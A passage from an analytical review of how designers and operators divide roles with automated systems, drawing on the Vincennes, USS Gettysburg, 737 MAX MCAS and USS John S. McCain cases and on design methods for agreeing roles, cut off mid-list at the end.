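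Fogarty's data support part of this account. About two minutes before the launch, one operator called up track number 4474 for five seconds and got data on an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner flying at about 445 knots, but its speed was about 380.

The timing fits less well. The system dropped track 4474 forty seconds after that operator looked at it, apparently before the tactical information coordinator first reported a descent. The mix-up could therefore explain some of the earlier confusion, including one operator's memory of a descent at over 20 miles, better than it explains the reports just before Rogers fired. Fogarty did rule out a "track crossover", but he meant two aircraft carrying the number 4131 at once, whereas Dotterway's account concerns the old number. The tapes cannot settle the matter because they did not record what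 Rogers and his senior advisers called up on their consoles.

If Dotterway is right, the operators believed that an aircraft kept the same track number, but the designers had built a system that could change it. *Machine Failing* argues that Aegis should at least have alerted the crew to the change. This seems reasonable, since operators have no reason to check for a change they think cannot happen.

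### Human error or design

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had performed excellently and that a captain relying on its data alone might not have fired. He attributed the mistakes largely to stress. Two Navy medical specialists proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced of a story unconsciously distort new information to fit it. Once the tactical information coordinator believed that an F-14 was attacking, he expected to see its altitude falling.

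*Machine Failing* places more of the blame on the designers and on a procurement process that gave sailors little say in the displays. It notes that the official report refers to Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. Counting names is a weak argument, since the same report recommended changes to both the large screens and the IFF gate. A stronger point is that stress and poor displays are compatible explanations. During those seven minutes, a gun jammed, the ship heeled over in a 30-knot turn, books fell off the consoles, and the main voice circuit was so busy that people struggled to speak on it. Mental subtraction is one of the first things to go wrong under such conditions, and the designers were building a system for combat.

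The designers seem to have expected a different kind of combat. Fogarty says that the Navy's tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft were designed mainly for the open ocean, where a ship has more time and meets fewer airliners. In the Gulf, air routes crossed at least half of the navigable water. Patriot's designers had similarly not expected batteries to stay in one place.

Rogers himself had also changed the division of work. For the Gulf, he moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him as force coordinator and also put him in charge of radio reports to the flagship. This left the ship's own coordinator post to an inexperienced officer who had not fully qualified for it and worked largely as a console operator. The tactical information coordinator thought this officer was weak and began to take the lead, and was reportedly yelling by the end. Rogers relied on his adviser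 to evaluate the reports. The adviser, who later said he "had no reason to doubt" the men who made them, passed them on unchecked.

Everyone on board may have agreed with RCA that people, not Aegis, should decide what the aircraft was, but they had no working agreement on which person would check the others. Crist wrote to the adviser to censure him for this, but Crowe recommended against the censure and the Secretary of Defense told Crist to withdraw it. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names the adviser as Commander Lustig.

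Crist and Crowe disagreed about whether Rogers would still have fired if nobody had misread the altitude or the IFF box. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, arguing that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been an assumed enemy flying towards the ship and ignoring warnings, and that an attacker might well climb or use a civilian code.

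The captain of USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged that the same aircraft was no threat, even though his ship had heard Vincennes call it an F-14. It was not going to pass close to him, it was emitting no radar signals, and he did not think an F-14 was much danger to a ship. However, nobody was shooting at Sides. The comparison suggests that the F-14 label did not by itself make firing inevitable, and that the gun battle mattered a great deal. The misreadings probably made the decision easier, but Rogers might well have fired without them.

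The crew's experience was also misleading. In the month before, American ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were commercial. A sailor who had learned from those challenges would have thought a challenged aircraft very unlikely to be an airliner.

### Two jets returning to the Truman

In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking the group with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Early on 22 December, Gettysburg's crew fired at two Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier, having mistaken both for cruise missiles.

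The two men in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit, and rescuers recovered them. The other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet, which landed safely. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the investigation, which the Navy released in December 2025.

IFF and Link 16, a data link over which friendly aircraft report their positions and identities, should have marked the jets as friendly. Both had been unreliable for weeks. Watchstanders told the investigators that the IFF display sometimes showed stale returns, left out replies in a military mode called Mode 5, or failed to match replies to the tracks shared between ships. Link 16 had dropped out repeatedly, including for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times.

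The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land and restored it only shortly before the engagements. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch in the combat information center changed while the jets were flying back. The new watch did not know that IFF was malfunctioning and believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

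### What a missing reply means when IFF is broken

Nothing in the published findings suggests that the Gettysburg watch misunderstood how Aegis was meant to divide the work. IFF and the data link were supposed to identify friendly aircraft, and people were supposed to judge the remaining contacts. But the equipment had stopped identifying friendly aircraft, and the operators did not know that this task had fallen to them. The identification supervisor on Vincennes was wrong about how his equipment worked, whereas the operators on Gettysburg could have known exactly how theirs worked and still been wrong about whether it was working that night.

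A hypothetical example shows how much it matters whether a crew knows its IFF is broken. Suppose there are ten friendly aircraft in the area for every incoming missile, and that working IFF gets a reply from 98 per cent of the friendly aircraft and never from a missile. If a track doesn't reply, the chance that it is a missile is about 83 per cent. If the ship's IFF is broken, no track ever replies, so the lack of a reply carries no information and the chance is only about 9 per cent. A crew that doesn't know about the fault may still assume 83 per cent and fire on a friendly aircraft, even if its reasoning is otherwise sound.

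In the Tornado incident, the fault was probably on one aircraft, so only that aircraft failed to identify itself as friendly. A fault on the ship can make every friendly aircraft appear unidentified, which would fit with Gettysburg's crew also targeting a third jet, though they did not fire at it.

The watchstanders' statements show that some people on board knew about the problem, but nobody passed the information properly up the chain of command or to the new watch. A better handover might have been enough, but the designers could have made it less necessary. Norman's complaint that automation is bad at reporting its own faults applies strongly to a display that keeps showing stale returns, because a blank screen would at least have prompted someone to ask why.

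There is less evidence about what the designers believed. Officers who briefed reporters said that a software fault in how IFF worked with other systems affected ships across the fleet, not just cruisers. The fighting, which involved more than 30 warships, exposed several such faults in Aegis. The Navy has spent over $55 million correcting them since the shootdown. If the makers of the software did not know about the IFF fault either, designers and operators shared the same mistaken belief about what IFF was doing. Repairs can remove these faults, but crews may find the next one just as hard to notice.

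Knowing that IFF was down would probably have made the crew more cautious, though perhaps not cautious enough. They could have looked for other evidence, and the investigators listed "multiple data points" that marked the jets as friendly. But the crew would still have believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, so they would have had little reason to care whether a track replied. Working IFF would have been a more reliable protection, because a reply would have given the crew reason to doubt both beliefs.

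### Training, fatigue and command on Gettysburg

In *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command mostly blames human factors: a lack of joint training, cohesion across the group, and "forceful backup", meaning a willingness to challenge a colleague's mistake. The statement does not mention the equipment faults.

There is a strong case that insufficient training was a cause. Gettysburg had operated with its strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The ship had no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen, and its captain was surprised to learn that jets returning from them had new orders to defend the group against drones and missiles. A crew that had worked with the carrier every day might have known better which aircraft were still in the air and noticed sooner that the data link and IFF were not showing them.

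Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on information from the ship's technology. This criticism, the usual description of automation bias, fits only part of what happened. It applies to people who had seen IFF fail repeatedly and still trusted it. The new watch had not been told about the failures, and telling them would have helped more than a warning against over-reliance.

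How much fatigue contributed is less clear. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that the investigators thought "physiological and psychological factors" may have made it harder for the watch to understand the situation. Those factors presumably include tiredness in the small hours after an evening of Houthi attacks, but the published accounts do not report how long anyone had been awake.

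Commanders outside the ship also had chances to intervene. After someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, the strike group's battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire. The investigators also thought that the admiral in charge of the group should have prevented the second shot. He may have had too little time to do so, because the crew fired both missiles within about a minute. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, had much more time and wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency.

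The investigators placed most of the blame on Gettysburg's captain, calling his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They judged it against all the information available to him, including information his watch had not given him. Crowe had judged Rogers by what was in his mind at the time, and cleared him. Because the standards differed, comparing the two verdicts reveals little about which captain made the worse mistake. Rogers might well have failed the standard the Navy applied to Gettysburg's captain, since the airliner's correct altitude was available at his own console.

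## Comparisons between services, manufacturers and development programmes

An accident investigation can show what a crew misunderstood, but it seldom shows whether another organisation with similar equipment would have avoided the mistake. Comparing organisations helps answer that question. Researchers have compared the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, Airbus with Boeing, and rigid software development with more flexible approaches.

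### The same functions in two services

In the US armed forces, two services run air-defence systems that can do much the same things. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, matched the functions of Patriot and Aegis as follows:

| Who does what | Aegis (Navy) | Patriot (Army) |
|---|---|---|
| People identify each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
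| Software identifies tracks | Three sets of rules, for IFF queries, identification and removing false tracks | Automatic identification mode |
| Software picks out threats and a person fires | "Auto SM" rules | Semi-automatic engagement mode |
| Software fires unless a person stops it | "Auto-Special" rules | Automatic engagement mode |

Both systems can run anywhere between mostly manual and almost fully automatic, and the commissioning service decides which setting is normal. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement mode the default for Patriot crews, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. The Army's drill-based training and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also pushed crews towards automatic mode.

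The Navy tended to rely on people for identification. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors take part in identifying a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and tells crews to get as many aircraft as possible onto a contact that does not reply.

The comparison shows how much of the role allocation a service decides itself. Even an engineer who knew every line of the software could not have said whether the operator's job was to identify aircraft or to monitor the computer's identifications.

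It is harder to show that these choices caused the accidents. Aegis and Patriot differ more than the table suggests. An Aegis crew can switch on the three sets of identification rules separately and limit automatic IFF queries to a chosen area, whereas Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode was that it was nearly all or nothing. Some of what looks like a Navy attitude may come from software that gave sailors more settings to adjust.

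The Navy's manual dates from three years after USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, so it may record a lesson from that accident and is weak evidence of what the crew had learned beforehand. Kahn and colleagues also treat Vincennes as a case of bias against automation, saying that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew failed to register this. Fogarty's investigation does not support this account, because people, not Aegis, classified the aircraft.

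Kahn and colleagues published their comparison in November 2024, a month before USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets. The Navy's larger watch team did not prevent that mistake. The 1991 manual may suggest why. It warns that IFF can fail, but says that a crew short of time and without a correct reply must assume the contact is an enemy. In that situation, sailors who had learned the manual thoroughly would treat the contact as hostile even though they knew that a missing reply proves little.

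Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. If so, the Tornado shootdown is the more likely example, because Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown depends on the system having been in automatic mode. A crew that approves whatever the software recommends gets much the same results in either mode.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that either approach can fail, which seems right. They do not say which service was safer, and their evidence could not show this. They count accidents but not engagements or friendly aircraft in range. The two services also had only a handful of accidents between them and differ in far too many ways besides their approach.

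### Who has the last word in an airliner

Airbus and Boeing disagree about whether the machine may overrule the person, a question that military designers also face. In an Airbus, which has "hard" limits, the pilot can fly freely within the range of speeds and attitudes that the manufacturer considers safe, but the computers block commands that would overstress the aircraft or cause a loss of control. A Boeing has "soft" limits, which the pilot can exceed, despite a warning, by pushing or pulling harder on the controls.

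According to Kahn and colleagues, either philosophy works if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it. Their main evidence is that these two companies build nearly every large passenger aircraft flown in the Western world and both have good safety records. They do not compare accident rates, and regulators, airlines and maintenance crews deserve some of the credit for those records. Still, the records make it hard to argue that only one philosophy is safe.

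Airline pilots also usually fly only one type of aircraft, because retraining for another is expensive. They therefore seldom have to remember which manufacturer's rules apply, an advantage that many military operators lack.

Each philosophy fails in its own way. In 2009, ice caused the speed readings to disagree on Air France flight 447, an Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, which the automation normally prevents, and it crashed in the Atlantic. Some critics concluded that protecting pilots so thoroughly had left them out of practice. French investigators found that the stream of failure messages did not help the crew work out what was wrong or which procedure to use.

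### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing's failure is the better-documented case, because aviation law obliged the company to say what it expected pilots to do. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying nose-high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how MCAS worked.

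MCAS operated only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If a sensor on either side of the aircraft showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, the software moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The pilot could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The pilot had final authority, as Boeing's philosophy required, but had to keep overriding MCAS to exercise it.

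Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake as "major", the second-lowest of four grades. It assumed in doing so that pilots would readily recognise the movement, could correct it without exceptional skill or strength, would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and would follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes cutting power to the stabiliser's electric motor.

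Boeing tested these assumptions with pilots in a simulator, but the engineers simulated only the movement of the tail and not the sensor failure that might cause it. In a real aircraft, a bad sensor also makes the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and sets off alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagree. Pilots in service would therefore have to deal with several symptoms at once, rather than the one clear symptom in the simulator.

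Three crews met the real failure, and none responded quite as Boeing had assumed:

- On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew in Indonesia countered several nose-down movements before noticing that the aircraft was making them by itself. The captain cut the power, restored it, saw the problem return and cut it again. The crew completed the flight.
- The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. They countered more than 20 movements over six minutes but not fully at the end, and all 189 people on board died.
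- On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling to hold it level. About half a minute before impact they seem to have restored the power, perhaps to let the motor help them. MCAS activated again, and 157 people died.

The first crew's survival somewhat supports Boeing's view that pilots did not need to know about MCAS as long as they knew the general procedure. The Ethiopian crash is some evidence against the view that an explanation would have been enough. It happened four months after the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, ordered new instructions that described the failure and told pilots to leave the power off for the rest of the flight.

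Boeing had some warning that its assumptions about pilots were wrong. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, lists faulty assumptions about pilots' responses among the main causes of the crashes. According to CBS News' coverage of the investigation, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds, but in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification* reports that Boeing also left MCAS out of the crew manuals and tried to persuade regulators not to require simulator training.

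The pilots therefore did not know what the software did, and Boeing misjudged how they would respond. Correcting either mistake might have saved the two aircraft. A design that compared both sensors before acting might also have saved them, without relying on the pilots to understand the software.

MCAS controlled the aircraft directly and did not give advice, so lessons for decision aids have to be drawn from it with some care. The most useful lesson may be the value of writing down assumptions. Certification required Boeing to state its assumptions, so investigators could compare them with the flight recordings and see exactly where they failed. The British summary of the Tornado shootdown contains no such statement from Patriot's engineers. Written assumptions also need to be tested well. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop proper methods for checking how pilots respond to failures. A joint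 FAA and industry study had called for such methods in 2002.

### Operators who arrive at the end

Boeing's engineers put pilots in a simulator while designing the aircraft, but operators of military software have often had no chance to try it during design. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that this lack of operator involvement is a neglected cause of accidents.

Most American military software has come from waterfall development, in which contractors write down the requirements, then design, build, test and deliver the system. Operators usually first try it during testing, when changing the basic concept is very expensive. Yet Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that matter for safety are made at the concept stage.

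In Ding's theory, late operator input raises the risk of accidents in three ways. Designers may produce a confusing interface because no operator has tried it. Hawley told him that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. Designers may also fail to discover how operators will use the system, as when Patriot's software office assumed that no crew would leave the computer running for days. Even when testing reveals a hazard, the programme may leave it unfixed because a repair would cost too much or take too long.

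The Tornado case is an example of the last route. Ding quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who reports that operational testing had already shown that Patriot might mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. Nobody corrected the fault, and training did not mention it, so what the testers had learned in peacetime never reached the operators.

Ding offers his theory as an addition to two older ones. Normal accidents theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow pioneered, concerns systems that are complex, meaning their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning trouble in one part spreads before anyone can intervene. Such systems need central control to contain fast-spreading trouble, but they also need people on the spot who can improvise when the trouble is unfamiliar. Because no organisation can fully meet both needs, some accidents are inevitable.

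Supporters of high reliability theory are more hopeful, and believe a good organisation can prevent most accidents even with difficult technology. They studied organisations such as the US Navy's aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, which run dangerous equipment with very few accidents. They attribute this record to habits such as deferring to experienced people whatever their rank, learning from small failures, and moving authority up or down as the situation requires.

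If Perrow is right, designers and operators can share an understanding of everything they have thought of and still meet an interaction neither imagined. A service can build the shared understanding it needs through training after it receives the system, if the high reliability researchers are right. Ding thinks much of the damage is done before then, because training can't make up for a bad display or reveal a hazard that the programme didn't disclose.

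To test his theory, Ding examined Vincennes, the Patriot incidents and a collision involving the destroyer USS John S. McCain. He chose them partly because other writers had used them to illustrate the rival theories, which makes them a fairly demanding test of whether his own adds anything. However, they provide little evidence that waterfall development makes accidents more likely, because he started from known accidents and nearly every large military program of the period used that method. If 90 per cent of systems came from waterfall development and the method had no effect on safety, there would still be about a 73 per cent chance that three randomly chosen accidents all involved it. A better test would also include waterfall systems that worked well and flexibly developed systems that failed.

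### The collision of USS John S. McCain

The McCain case is the only accident Ding discusses that involved no weapon. It is also the clearest example of a crew misunderstanding which person and which console was responsible for a task. The ship's navigation system mostly carried out orders, so it was not a decision aid in the usual sense, but like Patriot, it had a setting that changed who could do what.

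The Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, which Northrop Grumman developed from 2008, replaced a destroyer's traditional steering controls with touch screens. The Navy wanted it partly so that as few as three sailors could stand watch on a bridge that could hold a dozen or more. The McCain received it in 2016. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica in 2019, found that the ship's system raised 63 alerts in August 2017. Most concerned steering, and the crew cleared most of them quickly.

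Commander Alfredo Sanchez, the ship's captain, came to distrust the system and often ran it in backup manual mode. He thought this gave him more direct control. Two other captains agreed that the automated functions were too complex for crowded waters. False alarms had led to disuse, much as Parasuraman and Riley predicted.

But backup mode also removed a safeguard. In normal mode, steering moved from one console to another only after sailors at both had pressed a button to confirm. In backup mode, sailors at any steering station could take control without this confirmation. The designers sensibly allowed this so that sailors elsewhere could steer immediately if an attack destroyed the bridge. Sanchez, however, was using the mode for routine sailing, and the manual on board was three years out of date.

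Before dawn on 21 August the McCain was approaching Singapore in one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. Sanchez had switched to backup mode at about 4:35 after another false alarm. Less than an hour later, the following happened in about five minutes:

1. At 5:19 Sanchez saw that the helmsman, Dakota Bordeaux, was struggling to control steering and speed together. He told Bordeaux to keep the steering and a second sailor, Dontrius Mitchell, to take the speed at a neighbouring console called the lee helm.
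2. During the change, control of the steering also moved to Mitchell's console. Neither man noticed. A small box of green text on each screen was the only sign.
3. Bordeaux had been holding the rudder slightly to the right against the current. With nobody doing this, the ship began to drift left. At 5:20:39 he reported a loss of steering.
4. The sailors moved control of the two propeller shafts one at a time, which unlinked the throttles. When an officer ordered the ship to slow, Mitchell slowed only the left shaft. The right one kept pushing, and the ship turned left faster.
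5. At 5:23:01 sailors at a backup station in the stern pressed an emergency button and took over the steering. According to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, their station was already set to 33 degrees left, so the rudder swung the wrong way. Seconds later somebody pressed the same kind of button on the bridge and took control back.
6. The stern station regained control at 5:23:27. At 5:23:58 an oil tanker, the Alnic MC, struck the McCain's left side. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

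*Machine Failing* describes confusion over which station controlled each propeller's thrust. According to the safety board's more precise findings, which PassageMaker reprints, the crew lost track of the steering. The problem with thrust was that the throttles were no longer linked and nobody on the bridge was checking what Mitchell did with them.

The crew's confusion about the emergency button is the best evidence that a misunderstanding changed the outcome. The button gave control to the station where it was pressed, but many of the crew believed it sent control to the stern. The board found that if the crew had pressed it at the main console when Bordeaux first reported the problem, they would have regained the steering and probably avoided the collision. Investigators rarely say so directly what a better-informed crew would have achieved. However, the crew would still have had to think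 of pressing the button, and they believed that the steering itself had failed.

### Three explanations for one collision

Each theory can explain part of this accident. The McCain was in a crowded strait with a complex system and very little slack, conditions in which normal accidents theory predicts accidents. But most of what went wrong was foreseeable. An engineer could have predicted that two linked throttles might become unlinked during a transfer of control, and the system's displays did nothing to make this obvious.

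High reliability theory has more support. NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* names the Navy's poor oversight as the probable cause. That oversight led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The report lists backup mode as a contributing factor. The chief petty officer who trained the helmsmen had received at most an hour of instruction, and Mitchell had come from a cruiser with a very different console. The watch team was also acutely tired, and Sanchez had declined to add sailors because he wanted the crew to rest.

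Ding points out that one part of the case counts against that theory. The theory's supporters admire experienced operators who bypass the official procedure when it doesn't suit the situation, but Sanchez was an experienced operator, and he removed a safeguard by doing so. Bypassing a procedure is safe only if the operator knows what it protects against.

Ding's own explanation starts earlier, when the Navy modernised its bridges without consulting its human factors specialists. The Navy seems to have asked the fleet about the touch screens only after the collision. Crews "overwhelmingly" preferred mechanical controls, and technicians had been disabling some of the touch screens because accidental taps moved the rudder. The board agreed that the design had made the crew's errors more likely, but did not name it as the probable cause.

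Better training would probably have prevented this collision, since a crew that had practised the transfer would have known where to look. Earlier consultation might have made such training less necessary. A single accident can't show which remedy would prevent more collisions across the fleet. Most crews evidently coped with the system, as destroyers had sailed with it since 2011 without a major accident.

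In response, the Navy told every destroyer captain using the system to divide steering and speed between two sailors, the same order that had started the trouble. That order had been dangerous because the change was made in heavy traffic by sailors who had hardly practised it. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* also recommended keeping the computer-assisted mode on except in an emergency, which would restore the division of work that the designers intended. The Navy also decided to bring back physical throttles, with installation due to start in summer 2020, according to Professional Mariner. Ding doubts that operators will have much say in the redesign, but the crews had asked for the throttles.

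### Planning flights out of Kabul

By contrast, Ding describes how operators helped to shape software throughout its development at Kessel Run, the US Air Force's own software unit. Kessel Run took over from a Lockheed Martin programme, begun in 2006, to modernise the centres that plan air operations. After ten years, that programme still had little contact with users. Kessel Run's teams release a basic version early, watch people use it and keep revising it.

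In August 2021 the Air Force used Slapshot, a Kessel Run planning tool, during the evacuation of Kabul. Planners had to fit arrivals and departures into precise time slots at an airport that was not used to such traffic. Partway through, the tool stopped loading. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it could handle the normal number of missions, but the evacuation raised that number tenfold within days. The team added computing capacity and changed the display to fit more missions into less space. Liaison officers passed on what the planners needed, and engineers tested each change on a separate copy of the system. The repair took 12 hours. The airlift evacuated 122,300 people, according to Coleman in *Kessel Run's SlapShot saves lives*.

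The fault looks like Ding's third route, in which a programme knows about a hazard and leaves it in place. Kessel Run knew that the tool would perform poorly with many more missions and had put off fixing this until the following summer. Flexible development did not prevent the problem, but it let the team fix it quickly, whereas Patriot crews at Dhahran waited ten days for corrected software.

Kabul supports few further conclusions. It was a single operation lasting 17 days, and much of the detail comes from people who worked for Kessel Run. A failure might have sent an aircraft to an airport that would not take its passengers, which is serious but not comparable to shooting one down. The fault was also easy to notice, because users complain at once when a page doesn't load. A team that relies on complaints may hear nothing when a crew wrongly believes that the software has ruled out friendly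 aircraft, because everything appears to be working.

Ding acknowledges several of these limits. He also accepts that continuous releases without a full specification may be the wrong approach for systems such as nuclear command and control. Frequent revision also burdens operators, since each release can change the division of work they have just learned. Northrop Grumman kept improving the destroyers' navigation system, and ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* notes that the consoles and software varied from ship to ship.

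### Which operators designers should ask

"Operator input" can also mean very different things. The Navy reviewed the requirements for Aegis. Matt Jaffe, the engineer who wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing, told Ding that RCA sent the Navy a specification and the two sides met once for a few hours. The officers who commented were senior members of the project team without operational experience of such systems. The design therefore had formal user approval even though nobody who would operate the console had seen it.

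Jaffe also conceded that his managers had some reasonable objections to the indicator. The display had little spare room, more information might overload the crew, and the radar's beam was too broad to measure changes in altitude very precisely. Experienced operators might have accepted those objections or found a way round them. Either way, they would have learned that they had to work out whether an aircraft was climbing, and RCA would have learned how likely they were to manage this in battle.

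None of these comparisons measured whether designers and operators understood the role allocation in the same way. Kahn and colleagues inferred attitudes from doctrine and training manuals, and Ding inferred misunderstandings from how contractors worked and what later went wrong. Neither asked a system's engineers and its crews the same questions about who does what. A programme could do this before the first accident, and it would cost little compared with redesigning a ship's bridge.

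## Interviews and design studies on agreeing roles before a system is built

Before anyone writes the software, designers can ask operators what they expect the machine to do, while the answers are still easy to act on. Researchers have asked this in interviews, and engineers have developed several ways to write down a role allocation in enough detail for people to disagree with it. Few of them have tested whether these methods make the finished system work better.

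### Asking about a job that does not exist yet

Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, interviewed 27 experts on unmanned aircraft and boats. At the time, running one vehicle took two or three people, but the US military expected that one person would eventually supervise several vehicles on several missions. Nobody had this job yet, so the researchers asked people with experience of the existing jobs to imagine it.

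They started with a grid of tasks. Its rows were roles, such as sensor operator or mission commander, and its columns were monitoring, detecting, assessing and deciding. They made the first version from sticky notes so that people would feel free to rearrange it. Six experts from a naval exercise and a military test site suggested corrections.

Thirteen experts from a commercial supplier of unmanned aircraft then coloured in the grid with highlighters, once for current practice and once for an ideal system about 20 years away. For the task of noticing a fault in the vehicle, the five colours meant:

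1. **Fully human:** the operator watches all the readings.
2. **Human delegated:** software flags every abnormal reading, and the operator decides which ones matter.
3. **Human supervised:** software flags a selection, and the operator approves or dismisses each one.
4. **Nearly autonomous:** software decides which readings matter, and the operator has a limited time to dismiss them.
5. **Fully autonomous:** software decides, and the operator cannot review the decision.

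Going from the third colour to the fourth is the same change as going from management by consent to management by exception.

The experts marked most current tasks as fully human, including everything the mission commander did. For the future, they assigned much of the detecting and assessing to software, but wanted people more involved in choosing a course of action, in the mission commander's work and in critical events.

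This is a sensible division, but the interviewers had partly suggested it. They had told the experts that a human supervisor would always be critical, and given them criteria that included how much experience a task required and how serious a failure would be. The experts also discussed their answers as a group, which tends to reduce disagreement. Cook and Smallman warn that current users have little experience of relying on automation and cannot say definitively what the future job will involve.

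### Where the existing tools fell short

The experts could speak more reliably about the equipment they already used. One said it felt as though "90% of our training" went on developing and teaching work-arounds. Operators wrote on their screens with dry-erase markers to flag important readings, or to record a starting value so they could see whether it had changed. The designers had left them to remember the earlier value, much as sailors using the Aegis display had to work out for themselves whether an aircraft was climbing.

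Pilots of the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, received an alert whenever the aircraft was not close to its assigned altitude. Sometimes the aircraft was in a mode that temporarily prioritized speed over altitude, and it would correct itself. But the same alert appeared when the speed lever was not fully forward, a position that saved fuel, and then the aircraft would not return to its assigned altitude on its own. Pilots had to check several other displays to find out which of the two had caused the alert.

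Cook and Smallman note that these systems generally held the information needed to interpret their alerts but did not bring it together. The designers had automated detection and left diagnosis to the pilot by default. The remedy here was a better alert. A better understanding of roles would have helped very little, because a pilot who knew about this division would still have had to search the other displays.

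Eight trainers from a US Air Force school for drone crews then described what they would need from future software that detects faults. They wanted to see the type and severity of a problem at once, but were willing to look up details such as exactly how long it would last. The researchers avoided asking about display formats because the displays people prefer are often a poor guide to what helps them.

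The study was detailed, but it did not compare operators' beliefs with designers'. Staff from a supplier allocated the tasks, and nobody asked the Air Force trainers to colour in the same grid separately.

### From interviews to requirements

McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) wrote the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. American military programmes lacked a process for applying research on people and automation, and the team wrote the guide to provide one.

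The method begins with 90-minute interviews of at least three to five experts in each role. Interviewers ask the experts to describe a time when they were confused about what the system was doing, and to say which part of the job they would worry about if a newcomer took over. They also listen for differences between how designers intended the automation to be used and how people use it. Analysts sort the answers into themes and turn them into requirements for the new system, starting from a general list based on published research.

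Three groups of requirements on that list bear directly on roles:

- **Common ground:** people and software keep each other informed about goals, progress and the problem they are trying to solve.
- **Understanding of roles:** the software "understands" which tasks belong to it and which belong to the person.
- **Capability awareness:** the software recognises when its abilities do not match the task, and tells the operator. It also reports how much autonomy it currently has.

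Another requirement is that the software notify people when the level of automation changes, because their responsibilities may change with it. The IFF display on USS Gettysburg would have failed the capability requirement because it sometimes showed stale returns without warning.

The role requirement is harder to use because a tester cannot easily check whether software "understands" the operator's role. A programme would have to replace it with an observable requirement, such as that the software repeats an alert if the operator has not opened the track's data within ten seconds.

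Some of the general requirements also conflict. One is to keep automation subordinate to the operator at all times, while another is to consider giving it final authority over some time-critical decisions. McDermott and colleagues expect each programme to adapt the list, so the conflict is not necessarily a mistake. But two teams using the same guide could differ, as Airbus and Boeing did, on whether the operator or the automation has final authority.

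Most of these requirements concern exchanges between the operator and the machine during a mission. The closest to shared understanding between operators and designers is a short requirement that designers document their philosophy and reasoning and make them available to users.

### Working out who depends on whom

A list of who does what can leave out the help people and machines need from each other. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, developed interdependence analysis to include it. Whereas Fitts's 1951 list compared people and machines in general, their method compares particular team members on each part of a particular job. The analysis has five steps:

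1. Break the job into small tasks, and list the knowledge, skills and abilities each one requires.
2. List the possible arrangements. In one the robot performs the task and a person supports it, and in another they swap.
3. Rate each possible performer. Green means able to do the task alone, yellow means able but not fully reliable, orange means able only with help, and red means unable.
4. Rate each possible supporter. Orange means that the performer cannot manage without this help, yellow that it would improve reliability, green that it would improve efficiency, and red that no help is possible.
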